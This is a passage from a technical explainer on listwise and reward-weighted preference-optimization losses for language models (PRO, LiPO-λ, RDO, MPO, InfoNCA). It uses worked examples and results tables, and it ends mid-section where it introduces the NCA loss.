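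The SFT term mattered more than the reward scores suggest. Without it, the model trained on lists with Alpaca's responses gained a point of reward, but its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference text, fell from 22.1 to 18.3. When the researchers also removed the reward-gap scaling, reward fell to 32.3 and BLEU to 2.1, because nothing in the list loss kept the probability of good responses high.

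Three human annotators only slightly favoured responses from a PRO model trained on lists of two over the dataset's own preferred responses. PRO won 22.5% of the comparisons, tied 56.3% and lost 21.3%. GPT-4 favoured PRO more clearly, by 55% to 41%.

### Limiting the push on poor responses

The collapse in that ablation fits a concern that Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) raised in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*. They sampled six chains of reasoning for each mathematics or commonsense question and sorted them into right and wrong. Wrong answers from a fine-tuned model are still mostly fluent, sensible text, and the model got worse when a loss pushed the probabilities of those answers down without limit.

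Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first blocks the gradient through the poorer responses, so the loss can correct the ranking only by raising the probability of the better ones. The second adds a term that raises a poorer response's probability when its average log-probability falls more than a set margin below the lowest among the responses ranked above it.

Among the responses ranked above D, C has the lowest score, −1.2. With a margin of 0.5, D's floor is −1.7, so the loss would push D down from −0.9 but raise it if it fell below the floor. For ranked lists, the floor worked slightly better than blocking the gradient. The experiments also showed that DPO, RRHF and PRO, which have no such constraint, needed one to perform well. PRO's SFT term protects the best response but doesn't directly protect B, C or D.

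### Choosing one winner and leaving the rest unranked

If the later choices add little, a simpler loss can leave them out. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, kept only the first Plackett-Luce choice and applied it to instructions with many requirements, such as a set tone or format. They wrote one response that met all the requirements and three that did not:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i^-}}$$

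The score *s*⁺ is the log-ratio of the good response, and the *s*ᵢ⁻ are the log-ratios of the *n* poor ones. In the running example, A would get a push of +0.75 and the other three −0.25 each. Pushing B down as much as D is reasonable when one response is right and the others have definite faults, but it fits poorly when quality declines gradually across the four. As training continues, the three penalties become unequal, because a poor response with a higher log-ratio gets a larger share of the downward push.

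In this first stage of training, three poor responses worked better than one. Qwen2.5-7B's strict accuracy on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions, was 34.0% with one and 38.4% with three, and a Tülu 3 model's was 31.6% and 35.0%. These results are from single runs. The gain may come as much from the variety of faults as from the number of responses, because the three were designed to differ. One ignored half of the subjective requirements, one ignored them all and one did the opposite of what was required. The loss also doesn't use the likely order among the three, though ignoring half the requirements is presumably better than ignoring all of them.

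### Giving more weight to mistakes near the top

Search engines face a similar problem because they must order many documents for one query, and users mostly look at the first few. The field that studies this, learning to rank, had developed many losses before they were used to train language models. In LiPO, Liu and colleagues treated the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. They found that most existing methods match known ranking losses. DPO on all pairs is the pairwise logistic loss, RRHF is close to a pairwise hinge, and listwise DPO and PRO share a loss from 2008 that maximises the probability of the whole order.

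All of these use only the order of the labels. If three responses have quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, the losses treat them exactly like three with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Liu and colleagues proposed LiPO-λ, which keeps the logistic loss on every pair but gives each pair its own weight:

$$L_{\lambda} = \sum_{i \succ j} \Delta_{ij} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{D(\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{D(\tau_j)}\right|$$

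The first factor in the lambda weight Δ depends on how much the two responses differ in quality. Each response has a label ψ between 0 and 1, which is the average probability that it beats a response from the list. Its gain is *G* = 2^ψ − 1. In the example, the Bradley-Terry formula gives labels of 0.77, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.23, so the gains are 0.70, 0.51, 0.32 and 0.18.

The second factor depends on the two responses' ranks under the current policy. A response's rank τ is its position when the list is sorted by log-ratio, and its rank discount is *D*(τ) = log(1 + τ). With logarithms to base 2, 1/*D* is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third and 0.43 for fourth. The difference in 1/*D* between first and second place is therefore more than five times the difference between third and fourth.

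Suppose that after some training the log-ratios order the responses B, A, D, C. A and B are in the wrong order, and so are C and D. The gap in gain is 0.19 between A and B and 0.15 between C and D, so the two mistakes are about equally large in quality. But LiPO-λ gives A and B, in the top two places, a weight of 0.070, and C and D, at the bottom, a weight of 0.010, which is one seventh as much. The weights change during training because the ranks change.

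Each pair's weight is the change in discounted cumulative gain (DCG) that would result from swapping the two responses. DCG is a standard measure of ranking quality that adds up *G*/*D*(τ) over the list. In the example, swapping A and B would raise the DCG by 0.070.

To compare the losses, Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a 770-million-parameter T5 model after SFT. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model labeled the responses by comparing every pair. The table shows how often the trained models' outputs beat the target text from the SFT data, on summaries of Reddit posts and on HH dialogues. The ranking model judged one set of comparisons and PaLM 2, a larger Google model, judged the other.

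| Loss on lists of eight | Summaries, ranking model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, ranking model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge on all pairs | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| Logistic on all pairs (DPO) | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce (listwise DPO) | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The Plackett-Luce loss did no better than the logistic loss on all pairs, despite its firmer statistical basis. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the loss imposing a complete order regardless of the labels, which hurts when several responses are about equally good. The loss also pushes hard on the last response initially, which may contribute. Liu and colleagues label this loss "PRO", but they used log-ratios and no SFT term, so their result does not contradict PRO's.

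LiPO-λ scored highest in every column, though its lead on summaries was within the margin of error when PaLM 2 was the judge. The ranking model's scores are less reliable because the same model was used to label the training data and select the checkpoint. The human ratings are more convincing evidence, with raters picking LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for the logistic loss and 16% for Plackett-Luce. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

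With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ still led, but by only about one to two points. On OpenAssistant, a dataset with human rankings of three responses, it beat the target text 27.1% of the time, against 25.5% for the logistic loss and 23.5% for Plackett-Luce. That test had only 155 prompts, so the differences amount to two to six answers.

Both factors in the weight were useful. Results were worse when the researchers fixed either the gain difference or the discount difference at one. If both are fixed at one, the loss is DPO on all pairs.

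*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) trains the model to optimise a ranking measure, normalized DCG, which divides the DCG by the highest value possible for that list, so that a perfect order scores 1. DCG changes only when two responses swap places, so gradient training needs a smooth approximation of it. The paper reports better results than earlier pairwise and listwise losses across several benchmarks, but its rankings come from a reward model that may not fully match human preferences.

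### Does the policy learn the right order?

All these losses train the policy to score better responses higher. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, measures whether it does. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most of the well-known models they tested, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, scored below 60% on common preference datasets, where guessing would score 50%. On one dataset, Zephyr ranked 54% of pairs correctly when they averaged log-probabilities over tokens, and 42% when they used total probability.

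One reason is that DPO's log-ratios can be in the right order while the probabilities are not. Suppose each response in the example has 100 tokens, and the total log-probabilities are −100 for A, −80 for B, −120 for C and −90 for D. The optimal policy adds *r*/β to each of these, plus the same constant for all four. If β is 0.1, one point of reward adds 10. A then gains 30 on D, which started only 10 ahead, so A moves above D. But A stays below B, which started 20 ahead of it, and C stays below D, which started 30 ahead of it. Even perfect training would therefore leave two of the six pairs in the wrong order. Getting all six right would require a β below about 0.033.

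Chen and colleagues turned this into a condition on the DPO loss. If the reference model's log-probability is higher for the worse response than for the better one by *c*, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on the pair is at most −log σ(β*c*). The loss starts at 0.69 and has to fall to 0.31 for A and D, and to 0.05 for C and D. The loss on a pair can therefore fall substantially without changing which response is more probable.

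They observed this when they trained three models on HH-RLHF. In the Pythia-2.8B run, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched by the time the model started to overfit. Training mostly widened the gap in pairs that were already in the right order.

They also calculated the accuracy that perfect optimisation would reach with the same reference models. The median over a range of betas was above 90% for most of the models, so the conflict with the reference model explains only a small part of the shortfall. But the true maximum is probably lower, because they treated a preference as almost certain whenever all the raters of a pair agreed, and agreement among a few raters is not enough evidence for that.

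A model can be trained successfully and still have low ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their runs, it rose with the win rate only while the policy stayed near the reference model. Further away, it kept rising as the win rate fell. In the RRHF experiments, PPO learned to write better answers but barely improved at ranking answers written by others. RRHF and PPO produced answers with the same average reward, −1.03, but RRHF's policy ranked 61.8% of test pairs correctly and PPO's only 46.0%, compared with 45.1% for Alpaca before training.

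RRHF has an advantage on this test because its loss acts on the average log-probabilities that the test compares, but its accuracy was still below the 68.5% of the reward model it learned from. Wang and colleagues tested four SFT models before applying any ranking loss. The models distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning in 68–73% of pairs on mathematics and about 62% on commonsense questions. The models that solved more problems also ranked better, but four models are too few to show that one ability causes the other.

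### Replacing the comparisons with fixed roles

Haldar and colleagues (2026) return to this test with a loss called f-RPO. It treats each response partly as a good example and partly as a bad one, in proportions that depend only on the response's rank. The higher a response ranks, the more it counts as a good example and the less as a bad one. The loss does not compare scores within a list.

| | A | B | C | D |
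|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight as a good example | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Weight as a bad example | 0 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Difference | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.64 |

Over many prompts, these weights define one distribution of mostly higher-ranked responses and another of mostly lower-ranked ones. The loss estimates how far apart the two distributions are, and the choice of distance measure determines how the pushes change during training. The two measures that worked best were reverse KL and total variation, and their losses for one prompt are

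$$L_{\text{RKL}} = \sum_i \big[\, g_i\, e^{-s_i} + b_i\, s_i \,\big] \qquad L_{\text{TV}} = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i (g_i - b_i)\, \sigma(s_i)$$

where *g* and *b* are the weights as a good and a bad example.

With reverse KL, the initial pushes equal the differences in the table. The upward push on a response shrinks as its log-ratio rises, while the downward push stays constant. B would settle at a log-ratio of about 1.4, where its two pushes balance. D has no upward push on this list, so its log-ratio would keep falling unless D ranked higher in other lists or training on similar text stopped the fall. With total variation, the push on every response fades as its log-ratio moves far from zero in either direction. A very poor response therefore stops affecting the update, much as it would with a floor.

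Haldar and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the optimal log-ratios follow the order of the rewards. The probabilities follow the same order only if beta is small enough for differences in the log-ratios to outweigh differences in the reference model's log-probabilities. The same limit appeared in the example with 100-token responses.

In the experiments, five models of different ability answered UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model ranked the answers. The researchers kept only lists with clear gaps between neighbouring answers, which suits a loss that uses only ranks. They measured the Spearman correlation between the policy's ranking and the reward model's, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation was 0.03 before training, 0.10 after DPO on pairs, 0.11 after listwise DPO, 0.15 with total variation and 0.16 with reverse KL.

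Switching from pairs to lists therefore gained about 0.01, and switching from listwise DPO to f-RPO gained roughly three to four times as much. Every method also trained for the same number of steps, so the methods using lists of five probably saw more text than those using pairs. The ranking remained poor in absolute terms. The reverse-KL model put 56.7% of pairs in the right order, up from 51.6% before training, and identified the best of five responses 28.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

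The models' written answers improved more than their rankings did. An AI judge compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting point, a base model without instruction training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the total-variation model won 81% of the comparisons, listwise DPO won 57%, and a method based on a Mallows model won 59%. In a Mallows model, a ranking becomes less likely the more it departs from a central order. The results were much closer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at 55% for total variation, 49% for listwise DPO and 51% for the Mallows method. The choice of list loss can therefore matter a great deal, but these comparisons did not include DPO on pairs, so they don't show how much was gained by training on lists instead of pairs.

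## How can a loss take account of how much better one response is?

Most ranking losses use only the order of the responses, so they treat a near-tie the same as a wide gap in quality. LiPO-λ's pair weights depend on the size of the gap, but also on the policy's current ranking. A simpler method is to multiply each pair's loss by the gap between the two rewards.

*Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to accessorize a strapless dress. Two responses suggest jewellery, a belt or a clutch bag, and are about equally good. A third, which just offers some web links, is much worse. A loss that uses only the order of the responses puts as much weight on separating the two good answers as on separating either of them from the bad one.

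### Multiplying each pair's loss by its reward gap

Reward Difference Optimization (RDO) adds a coefficient to an existing pairwise loss:

$$L_{\text{RDO}} = \sum_{(w,l)} R^{\alpha}\, L(y_w, y_l) + L_{\text{reg}}, \qquad R = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

*L* can be the DPO loss or RRHF's hinge, and *L*_reg is any term that keeps the model close to its starting point, such as RRHF's SFT loss. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the coefficient has no effect, and at 1 each pair counts in proportion to the gap between its two scores. In the running example, A scores three points above D and one point above B, so the pair A–D counts 3 times as much as A–B when α is 1 and 1.73 times when α is 0.5.

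The gradient for DPO takes one extra step to derive. The coefficient comes from a separate reward model, so it doesn't depend on the policy's parameters and differentiation leaves it unchanged. The derivative of −log σ(*z*) is −σ(−*z*), and here *z* is the difference between the two log-ratios. Each training step therefore moves the parameters in the direction

$$R^{\alpha} \cdot \beta\,\sigma\big(s(y_l) - s(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

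Two factors now scale the update. The reward coefficient *R*^α stays fixed throughout training. The error factor βσ(*s*(*y*_l) − *s*(*y*_w)), which also appears in ordinary DPO, shrinks as training raises *s*(*y*_w) relative to *s*(*y*_l).

*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), which applies a similar weight outside language modeling, shows how the error factor alone can favor a pair with a smaller reward gap. Suppose the policy gives the correct choice a probability of 50% in a pair with a large reward gap and 8% in a pair with a negligible one. Leaving β aside, the error factors are 0.5 and 0.92, so the pair with the negligible gap gets nearly twice the push. If the gaps were 3 and 0.1, multiplying by them would change the pushes to 1.5 and about 0.09.

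Across a whole list, the coefficient matters only when the rewards are unevenly spaced. With α and beta at 1 and all six pairs in the loss, the initial pushes in the running example are +3, +1, −1 and −3. These are exactly double the pushes from unweighted DPO on all pairs, so their proportions are the same. The picture changes if B and C are nearly as good as A:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
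| Reward | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −1 |
| DPO on all pairs | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| The same with α = 1 | +1.65 | +1.45 | +1.25 | −4.35 |

Without the coefficient, training lowers the probability of C, a good response that ranks third. With the coefficient, training raises C's probability almost as much as A's and lowers only D's. When α is 1, the initial push on each response is proportional to its reward minus the list's average reward.

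The coefficient determines how strongly a pair affects the model's update, but not how far apart the two responses should end up. The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the log-ratios separate, whether the rewards differ by one point or three. (Losses that fit the rewards directly do set a target for the gap.) Wang and colleagues argue that the coefficient therefore leaves DPO's optimal solution unchanged and affects only how fast the model learns each pair.

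The model can't adjust every pair separately, because all pairs share the same parameters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. When improving one pair makes another worse, the coefficient influences which of them the model gets right.

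### Results on dialogue and summaries

Wang and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on the HH dialogue data with RRHF, using six responses per prompt, and with DPO, using two. Each method took its reward gaps from its own reward model, and the other method's reward model served as an independent check. The table gives the average reward of the answers the trained models produced by always choosing the most probable next token.

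| Method | RRHF's reward model | DPO's reward model |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF | −0.724 | −0.086 |
| RRHF, α = 0.5 | −0.658 | −0.043 |
| RRHF, α = 1 | −0.694 | −0.023 |
| DPO | −1.010 | 0.210 |
| DPO, α = 0.5 | −0.961 | 0.279 |
| DPO, α = 1 | −0.962 | 0.281 |

Adding the coefficient raised the reward in every case, including on the reward model not used in training. The improvement to DPO was small in absolute terms but large relative to the gain from DPO alone. On RRHF's reward model, Alpaca started at −1.068, DPO raised this by 0.058, and adding the coefficient raised it by another 0.049.

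Increasing α did not reliably improve results. For RRHF, α = 0.5 scored better on the reward model used in training, while α = 1 scored better on the independent one. For DPO, the two settings were practically equal. Wang and colleagues tried only these two values on HH and only 0.5 on summaries.

The two experiments also tested different uses of the coefficients. RRHF had several responses per prompt, so its coefficients could give some pairs of responses to the same prompt more weight than others, while DPO had one pair per prompt, so its coefficients could only give some prompts more weight than others. In RRHF, the coefficient also changes the size of the ranking loss relative to the SFT loss, which could account for part of the gain.

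On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries, the coefficient raised DPO's average reward from 3.03 to 3.46. RRHF's gain depended largely on how the model generated its text. Its average reward rose from −0.62 to 0.27 when the model always chose the most probable next token, but only from 0.847 to 0.860 with dynamic beam search, which keeps several candidate texts during generation.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a third model, moonshot-v1, then voted on 300 pairs of answers from each experiment:

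| Dataset and method | Weighted wins | Unweighted wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, RRHF | 79.0% | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| HH, DPO | 41.7% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| TL;DR, RRHF | 47.7% | 38.0% | 14.3% |
| TL;DR, DPO | 49.7% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The result for RRHF on HH is decisive. The other three leads are between 13 and 29 answers out of 300. Chance could explain any one of them, though all three are in the same direction.

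### Scoring two responses together

An ordinary reward model scores each response separately. Wang and colleagues suspected that this makes the gaps between scores inaccurate, since people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one. They therefore trained a difference model, which takes the prompt and both responses as a single text and outputs one number, *f*(*x*, *y*₁, *y*₂). A positive number means the first response is better, and the number's size replaces the reward gap *R*.

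Because the model reads the responses in sequence, its output can depend on which comes first. Two penalties discourage this:

$$L_{\text{dup}} = f(x, y, y)^2 \qquad L_{\text{rev}} = \big[f(x, y_1, y_2) + f(x, y_2, y_1)\big]^2$$

The duplication penalty pushes the score towards zero when the model compares a response with itself. The reversal penalty pushes the score to change only its sign when the two responses swap places.

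On HH test pairs, the difference model agreed with the human label 71.5% of the time, and 70.8% without the penalties. A reward model built from the same Alpaca model reached 67.5% after one pass over the data and 69.8% after three. Most of the improvement therefore came from reading the responses together.

In the human evaluation for the RDO experiments, three graduate students compared RRHF using coefficients from the difference model with RRHF using coefficients from a reward model. They preferred the difference-model version in 45% of 300 cases and the reward-model version in 39%, a lead too small to rule out chance. The students did not compare weighted training with unweighted training, so the evidence that weighting helps at all comes from reward models and AI judges.

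The difference model takes longer to run as lists grow because it compares pairs of responses. For six responses, a reward model computes six scores, but the difference model has 15 pairs to compare. Scoring the six-response HH data took about four hours with the difference model and 55 minutes with the reward model, compared with 20 hours for RRHF training itself. With two responses per prompt, the difference model was faster, taking 20 minutes instead of 27, because it read each long dialogue only once.

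With ordinary rewards, the gap from response A to response C always equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Neither penalty enforces this on a difference model's scores for three different responses, so the model could even score A above B, B above C and C above A.

### Splitting the list at its average reward

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, take account of rewards without comparing every pair. Their method, MPO, calculates the average reward of a prompt's responses and puts those above it in a preferred set *Y*⁺ and the rest in a dispreferred set *Y*⁻. In the running example the average is 0.5, so A and B are preferred and C and D are not. The loss is

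$$L_{\text{MPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in Y^+} w_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i \in Y^+ \cup Y^-} w_i\, e^{s_i}}, \qquad w_i = e^{\alpha_w |r_i - \bar r|}$$

where *s*ᵢ is a response's log-ratio, *r̄* is the average reward and α_w controls the strength of the weights. In the basic version every weight is 1. The fraction is then the probability that the first pick in a Plackett-Luce ranking, with log-ratios as the scores, comes from the preferred set. With one response in each set, the loss reduces to DPO.

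Let *P* be the weighted sum over the preferred set and *T* the sum over the whole list. The push on each response is

$$\text{preferred: } +w_i e^{s_i}\left(\frac{1}{P} - \frac{1}{T}\right) \qquad \text{dispreferred: } -\frac{w_i e^{s_i}}{T}$$

*P* is always smaller than *T*, so every preferred response goes up and every dispreferred one goes down. The weights affect only how much.

| | A | B | C | D |
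|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| MPO | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Weighted MPO (α_w = 1) | +0.37 | +0.13 | −0.13 | −0.37 |
| Weighted MPO with signed distances | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The last row shows why the weights must use the absolute distance. An appendix to the paper describes the method with signed distances, which give a response below the average a weight below 1. D, the worst response, would then get a third of the push that C gets. The main text and the published code use absolute distances, which concentrate training on the best and worst responses, as intended.

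When all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, RDO's coefficients approach zero, so the prompt hardly affects training. MPO's weights instead approach 1, so it still raises the probabilities of responses just above the average and lowers those of responses just below it. Gupta and colleagues show that MPO's loss reaches its minimum only as the probabilities of the dispreferred responses approach zero, which is a harsh target for a response that fell just short of the average.

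They also claim that using *n* preferred responses per prompt reduces "alignment bias" at a rate of 1/√*n*. Bias here means the difference between the average of some attribute, such as length, over the trained model's responses and its average over all acceptable responses. The proof takes *n* independent samples of acceptable responses and applies the standard result that a sample average gets closer to the true average as the sample grows. It then assumes that the trained model reproduces the sample average. The proof doesn't use the MPO loss, so it would apply equally well to SFT on *n* good responses.

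The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which correct for the AI judge's preference for longer answers. The base models were trained on UltraFeedback's existing responses. The Instruct models generated five responses per prompt and were trained on the top two and bottom two.

| Starting model | DPO | MPO | Weighted MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 16.6 | 18.4 | 20.3 |
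| Llama-3-8B base | 16.9 | 18.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 26.8 | 28.2 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.3 | 49.0 | 52.1 |

The largest gain over DPO, on Llama-3-8B Instruct, is the least reliable. Gupta and colleagues took the DPO scores for the Instruct models from an earlier paper on SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The DPO models in that paper were trained on responses labeled by different reward models, so better labels may explain part of the gain.

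Comparing MPO with weighted MPO isolates the effect of the weights, which added between 1.3 and 3.1 points in all four settings, with standard errors of about 1.4 for the Instruct models. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical requests, the weights made almost no difference to the base models. With a poorly chosen reward scale, weighted MPO's win rate on Mistral base fell to 14.4, below the 18.4 reached without weights.

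### What a reward gap measures

All of these methods assume that a gap of three points means more than a gap of one. But the reward model that supplies the gaps usually learns only from comparisons, in which a labeler says which response is better but not by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap is the log odds that a judge will prefer one response to the other, so it measures how predictable the choice is.

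How predictably people prefer one response to another may not reflect how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum compare a response that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model would assign both improvements the same large gap in score. When labelers are unanimous, the model's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the size of the gap depends partly on when training stops.

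Preference datasets also tend to contain only one comparison for each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum note, and one comparison cannot show how often people would make the same choice. A reward model can still estimate that frequency by generalizing from similar pairs. The gaps between its scores then reflect how consistently labelers favoured particular features, whatever they were. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a habitual preference for familiar formats or concise answers can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If the habit is strong enough, the fitted scores reverse the ranking that people would give after careful thought.

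The same paper proves that exact Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, such as A to B, B to C and back to A. When they don't, training still produces scores, but they only approximate the preferences. The formula also makes an assumption about noise. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), it holds when the difference between two responses' scores follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution.

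Whitfill and Slocum prove a more general limit. Suppose one model is better on a medical question and another on a question of style. A developer who cares mostly about medicine and one who cares mostly about style would give identical labels on each question but want different models. No training method that uses only those labels can satisfy both. Adding a reward gap doesn't help if the reward model was trained on the same labels.

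To measure the size of the preference, five labelers stated how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took about 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. CDPO, a variant of DPO, then fitted the difference between log-ratios to the stated amount. On unseen pairs, its squared error in predicting these amounts was 56% lower than DPO's. CDPO is trained to minimize this error, so some advantage was expected, but the result shows that the amounts were more than noise.

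A simulation by Whitfill and Slocum gives a better idea of how much knowing the true gaps helps. They treated one reward model's scores as the truth, gave CDPO the gaps and gave DPO only the direction of each preference. CDPO's improvement in average reward over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. The two methods performed about equally on pairs with small gaps, and CDPO's lead grew with the gap.

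With the real payment data, CDPO and DPO chose the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each pair was weighted by the stated payment, CDPO led 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse than DPO on matters of style, 55.6% to 66.7%, which is a desirable trade-off. These experiments changed both the loss and the labels, so they are stronger evidence for collecting better measurements of the gap between responses than for multiplying DPO's loss by that gap.

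### Are pairs with large gaps the most useful?

A gap can identify doubtful labels even if it measures only predictability. Wang and colleagues grouped HH test pairs by the size of the difference model's score and checked how often the model agreed with the human label.

| Size of predicted gap | Agreement with label | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 62.6% | 50–73% |
| 1–2 | 71.7% | 73–88% |
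| 2–3 | 85.3% | 88–95% |
| 3 or more | 97.7% | above 95% |

The last column is calculated by treating the gap as log-odds. The model was slightly overconfident in the middle two groups, but labels were more reliable when the gap was larger. Wang and colleagues suggest that RDO works because the coefficient slows learning from pairs with small gaps, which are more likely to be mislabeled.

Training on an easy pair may improve the policy little, even if the pair's label is reliable. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the reward model's gap between two responses with the policy's own gap, measured from average log-probabilities. If the policy's gap is already as large as the reward model's, more training on the pair achieves nothing, even if the reward model's gap is large. The paper therefore scores each pair by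 subtracting the absolute value of the policy's gap from the absolute value of the reward model's gap.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores. The models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher, respectively, than with a random 40%. Choosing pairs by the reward model's gap alone worked less well.

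In RDO, the error factor reduces the push from pairs that the policy has learned, but multiplying it by the coefficient is risky when the reward model is wrong. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favoured the correct answer by 5.5. If those were the scores in RDO with α at 1, the coefficient would be 6.2 and the error factor, leaving beta aside, would be 0.996, so the mistaken label would get almost the strongest push possible. The score that Huang and colleagues use gives this pair only 0.7, below the dataset's average of 1.3, because a strong preference from the policy lowers the score even when the policy disagrees with the reward model.

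Pairs with small gaps may need different treatment, not just a lower weight. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that DPO learned faster from easy pairs and separated them more widely, while difficult pairs weakened alignment. It still argues for keeping the difficult pairs, citing earlier work in which filtering them out hurt performance on trustworthiness tasks. *MixDPO* (2026) uses beta to represent the strength of preferences, because a single fixed beta treats every preference as equally strong. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) makes the adjustment earlier, by training the reward model with a margin that varies from pair to pair.

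The size of the gap may also matter less once it is clearly above zero. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that answers questions about images, using checklists to score 32 responses per prompt. The two responses in each pair had to differ by at least five checklist points. Among the pairs that qualified, choosing those with the largest gaps gave an average benchmark score of 61.0, compared with 60.8 for choosing at random and 60.0 for choosing the smallest gaps.

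## Can a model be trained to match the rewards themselves, and is that reinforcement learning?

Most of the losses so far use rewards to order the responses or to decide how hard to push each pair apart, without fixing how far apart two responses should end up. The exact solution to the standard goal does fix it. Rearranging the first step of the DPO derivation gives every response an ideal log-ratio:

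$$s^*(y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the running example, A should therefore end up exactly one point above B and three points above D, the same gaps as between their rewards. A loss can treat the log-ratios as predictions and the rewards as targets, much as CDPO did with the amounts labelers said they would pay.

The obstacle is again *Z*(*x*). DPO removes it by subtracting one log-ratio from another, and subtracting the list's average works just as well. A softmax also removes it. The softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so a constant added to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor and cancels.

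### Matching a softmax of rewards

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, used the softmax. Suppose that one of *K* responses comes from the optimal policy, the rest come from the reference model, and someone has shuffled them. The probability that response *i* is the one from the optimal policy is proportional to π\*(*y*ᵢ|*x*)/π_ref(*y*ᵢ|*x*), which depends only on its reward once *Z*(*x*) has cancelled. The policy under training makes the same guess from its log-ratios. The InfoNCA loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

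$$L_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \log p_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The reward temperature α controls how concentrated the targets are on the best response. With α at 1, the targets for A, B, C and D in the example are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, while the untrained policy predicts 0.25 for each. The push on each response is its target minus the policy's prediction, *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ, which gives +0.39 for A, −0.01 for B, −0.16 for C and −0.22 for D.

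The loss initially pushes B down slightly, although B's reward of 1 is above the average of 0.5. The softmax compares exponentials, and A's is so large that only a response with a reward above about 1.05 would start with an upward push. Lowering B is consistent with the optimal policy, which should write B about 5% less often than the reference model does if the four responses are typical of that model, because A takes up so much of the probability.

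As the temperature α approaches zero, all the target probability moves to A, and InfoNCA becomes the loss that *STAIF* uses. With only two responses, it becomes the DPO loss. When α is high, the softmax is nearly linear, so each response is pushed up or down in proportion to its reward's distance from the average, and B is pushed up.

### Giving each response its own target

Like RRHF's ranking loss, InfoNCA depends only on differences between scores, so all four log-ratios could fall by the same amount without changing the loss. Chen and colleagues saw the probability of preferred responses fall during both DPO and InfoNCA training. This worried them because it works against SFT and because in mathematics and coding the preferred response is often the correct answer.

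Their second loss, NCA, looks at one response at a time and predicts whether it came from the optimal policy or from the reference model:

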